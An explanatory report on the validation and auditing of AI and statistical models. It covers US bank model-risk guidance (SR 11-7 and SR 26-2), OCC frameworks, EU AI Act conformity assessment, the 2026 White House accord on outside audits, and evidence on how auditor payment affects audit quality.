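A "model" in this setting is a statistical or financial calculation, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three lines. The first line is the people who build the model and the lending staff who use it. The second line, usually part of the risk department, challenges their work. The third line is internal audit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), internal auditors generally evaluate whether the validation is rigorous rather than repeat it. An auditor might pick ten models, read the validators' reports and check whether anyone fixed the faults they describe.

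The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, called the second line's task "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. This depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus is tied to the number of loans has a reason to approve a doubtful model, one who lacks the mathematics may miss the fault, and one who lacks influence can write an accurate report that the lending department ignores. The 2026 guidance keeps the term and largely the same conditions.

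Bank validators do three main things, which include both verification and validation in the engineering sense.

- **Examine the concept.** They ask whether the model's assumptions, data and method suit its purpose. A model built on salaried borrowers may not suit the self-employed.
- **Compare outputs with outcomes.** If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted. If 300 did, chance is a poor explanation, although a recession might be a good one.
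- **Monitor the model in use.** They look for changes in customers, products or markets that make it less accurate.

The second task relies on outcomes that the bank eventually learns anyway, because borrowers either repay or default. Much of what a language model writes for a bank, such as a summary of a customer's complaint, has no later outcome that would show whether it was fair or accurate.

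The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider risk across all their models, including shared assumptions, data or methods that could make several fail at once. Such correlated errors can also occur when a bank checks one language model with another.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

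The regulators also changed how they describe independence. In 2011, they wrote that validation should generally be done by people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result. In 2026, they wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A separate department can indeed do careless work, but a bank's reviewers may find it hard to be rigorous about a model that their own manager wants approved. In the new guidance, the regulators still warn of conflicting incentives between developers and validators.

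SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. One commentary in American Banker argues that the regulators excluded these systems because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks must still govern them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a joint request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request imposes no rules, as The Financial Express points out. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

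The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for all AI. The OCC (2026) suggests stricter controls and "more independent validation" where a failure would do more harm, and gives less weight to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no requirements for banks. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

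In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

British guidance has a wider scope. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued five model-risk principles, one of which is independent validation. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover some uses of generative AI. In the EU, the main new requirements come from the AI Act, which treats judging an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI but lets the bank or supplier that built the system do the assessment itself.

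### When rerunning a model gives a different answer

A validator of a traditional credit model can rerun last year's applications and expect the same scores. If the scores differ, somebody has changed the code or the data, or the records are wrong. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently a minute later. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it. The supplier may also have updated the model since the original answer.

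According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework lets banks adjust how much, how often and how independently they check a system, based on its variability and its reliance on models that a supplier keeps updating. An earlier OCC report, quoted by Goodwin (2026), listed validation among the challenges of advanced AI because the industry's approaches are still evolving.

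Validators can use measured error rates and better records in place of exact reproduction. If a model misreads a certain loan document 10% of the time, a single run will probably look fine. The chance of thirty correct runs in a row is only about 4%, so repeating the test will usually expose the problem. Repetition alone will not expose a mistake that the model makes every time, so the validator also needs correct answers to compare against.

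Comparing two versions takes more test cases than people may expect. Suppose the old version gets 96% of 500 cases right and the new one gets 94% of another 500. The difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the new version may be no worse. Giving both versions the same cases usually produces a more precise comparison.

To investigate a past answer, the bank needs a record of the exact request, the documents given to the model, the model's version and settings, and the output. A validator can then check the answer against those documents, even if the model would never produce it again.

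A bank has less information for checking a model it buys, because the supplier may keep the code, training data and methods secret. SR 26-2 recommends that banks still validate purchased models, with their own staff or outside experts, and keep comparing the models' outputs with actual outcomes. A bank can test a purchased model on the bank's own documents, but it may not be able to find out why the model fails.

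### When the EU allows self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use. The assessment covers the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The system's provider, usually the company that developed it, can often do the assessment itself.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
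| --- | --- |
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education and personal credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow the official EU standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems that do not | An outside body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documents, and confirms that it developed the AI system as those documents describe. The Act does not require the checks to be done by staff who took no part in development. A self-assessed hiring system may therefore get less independent scrutiny than a credit model in a bank with a strong second line.

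National authorities approve the outside assessors, which are called "notified bodies". They must be independent of the provider, although the provider chooses one and pays it. A notified body can examine the training and test data, run its own tests and, if other methods are not enough, ask for access to the trained model. It can refuse or withdraw a certificate. A provider that substantially changes a certified system needs a new assessment, unless it planned the change and documented it in the original assessment.

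The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the official standards were not ready.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not apply conformity assessment to general-purpose models as such. Signatories to a voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

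### The White House accord

The main US commitment to outside audits is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Basu (2026) gives the harshest summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listing "police yourselves" among the terms.

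On 3 December, the companies agreed with the government's AI task force to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January deadline.

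The deadline for the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so a company may have to choose an auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor will measure. This order could work well if the auditors help make the standards testable, but an auditor who helped design a control would then have to judge their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same conflict and finds a larger gap in the accord, which does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omissions still matter.

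### Proposals for licensed verifiers

A government could decide who is qualified to audit by issuing licences. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this called "regulatory markets". The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would oversee the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

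A bill introduced in California in 2025, SB 813, used a similar idea. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill did not become law that year. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose their use of outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Free Press Journal reports that the White House accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

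Licensing would set a minimum level of competence, but it wouldn't remove verifiers' incentive to please clients. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the most lenient may attract the most business. Legal protection makes a lenient certificate worth more, so the government would need to find out which verifiers let problems through. It could retest a random sample of certified systems and compare the results.

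### What an audit can tell you about one output

An auditor may examine a company's procedures, the performance of its AI system or both. Even a very good audit can give only indirect evidence of whether a particular answer is right, which is what someone about to rely on that answer wants to know.

If an auditor tests a random sample of a system's outputs and finds that 1% are wrong, an output has a 1% chance of being wrong when nothing else is known about it. Usually something else is known, such as the type of request. Suppose that 95% of requests are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are unusual, with an error rate of 10.5%. The overall rate is 1%, but an answer to an unusual request is more than ten times as likely to be wrong as the average answer. An audit that reports error rates by type of request is therefore much more useful than one that reports only the average.

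An audit of procedures can show how reliably a company carries out its checks. If an auditor picks 60 finished reports at random and finds a completed source lookup for every one, the company probably skips the lookup in fewer than 5% of reports. This gives some assurance about the next report, but only against errors that a lookup can catch. An auditor who reads only the policy learns much less. Deloitte had a review process for its work for the Australian government, and its chief executive later admitted that staff had not followed it.

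The assurance also goes out of date. Desai describes a new offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which issues a certificate for AI agents. The offering combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. A developer can change a model many times in a quarter, so a buyer needs to know which version the assessors tested.

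Judging a system by a few good outputs is also a mistake. Checking one answer can correct that answer, but it reveals little about how the company tests its models or whether it would report a dangerous fault. Audits and checks of individual outputs are both useful, and a clean audit is a poor reason to stop checking prescriptions or court citations one by one.

### Access, payment, publication and consequences

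| Regime | Who pays | Who learns the result | After a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-line validation in a US bank | The bank | Managers, and supervisors if they ask | The bank may restrict, adjust or rebuild the model |
| EU self-assessment | The provider | The provider, and authorities if they ask | The provider must fix the system before selling it, and authorities can impose fines |
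| EU notified body | The provider | The provider, and authorities if the body refuses or withdraws a certificate | The provider cannot sell the system without a certificate |
| White House accord | The AI company | The company and its board committee | The company's own team deals with the risk |
| US government testing | The government | The government and the developer | The developer decides, since testing is voluntary |

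Bank validators often have the best access to models that the bank built itself, because they work in the same organisation. Government testers also have unusually good access. The Next Web reports that the US government's testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models that their developers never released. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can look for dangerous abilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre's parent department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Outsiders who investigate by invitation may depend on what the company supplies, as METR's staff did at OpenAI.

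Public reporting is weak in most of these regimes. In the EU, providers register most of the listed high-risk systems in a public database, but it contains a summary rather than the full assessment. In the United States, the government kept its framework for evaluating new models private. Nolan (2026) reports that critics warn officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions for making a weapon, but those reasons don't apply to the auditor's name, the audit's scope or the list of what the auditor could not examine. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and important findings.

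The EU's notified bodies have the strongest power after a bad finding, since they can keep a product off the market. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to drop recent policies, which the senator says make it harder for US bank supervisors to criticise banks and escalate those criticisms. Under the accord, an auditor whose client disputes a serious finding has no regulator to take it to, unless the contract or another law provides one.

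### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required some industrial plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 plants.

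Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit, a false acceptance rate of 88% or more. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, which was the purpose of the audits. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

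A change in who paid for bond ratings created a natural experiment. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while its competitor Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings, though a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate.

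A more reassuring study, *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002), found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. The researchers suggest that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. Congress restricted such consulting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and many people blamed the fees it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

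That restraint may be weaker for AI auditors. A company's bankruptcy can expose a bad financial audit, and investors can then sue. If an AI auditor's report stays private, few people can compare it with what happens later. The auditors under the White House accord will work for the companies that choose and pay them, as the auditors in Gujarat did under the system that failed. The Gujarat experiment suggests some fairly cheap changes. The companies could pay into a common fund, a third party could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests.

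### Cost, delay, expertise and box-ticking

Google can afford an expensive audit more easily than a company with ten employees can, and a requirement that only large firms can meet would protect them from competition. Desai proposes matching the audit work to the risk. US bank regulators take a similar approach. They aim their guidance mainly at large banks, and the OCC has told small community banks that it does not require them to validate their models every year. But company size alone is a poor measure of risk, because a small firm can supply a medical system to hundreds of hospitals.

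Delay is a stronger objection for developers in a race. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary government review of new models because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Fortune (2026) suggests that companies might have found a longer review period than the one in the final order too burdensome. SR 26-2 reduces the delay for banks by letting them use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and they limit the use or monitor it more closely. This works when the bank can reverse the damage from an early mistake, but it is much less suitable for releasing a model's weights, since the developer cannot take them back.

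Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that make them. According to The Next Web, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into running the government's testing centre. Excluding everyone who has worked for these companies would leave too few experts. An auditor can instead disclose past employment and shareholdings, and work in a team with people who have no such ties. Desai also recommends mixed teams because technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence.

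Box-ticking is the hardest of these problems to solve. RiskTemplate describes examiners using SR 11-7 as a compliance checklist, which gave banks a reason to produce documents whether or not these improved the models. The new guidance removes much of that pressure, which saves some paperwork for banks that do excellent validation work. But it also makes banks that do almost none harder to criticise, because an examiner can identify a missing validation report much more easily than judge "rigour" from outside.

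A regulator could avoid some of this by testing a bank's validators, or an AI company's auditor, with planted faults, as an organisation can test its human reviewers. The score would depend on how many of the faults they found, regardless of how many forms they had signed.
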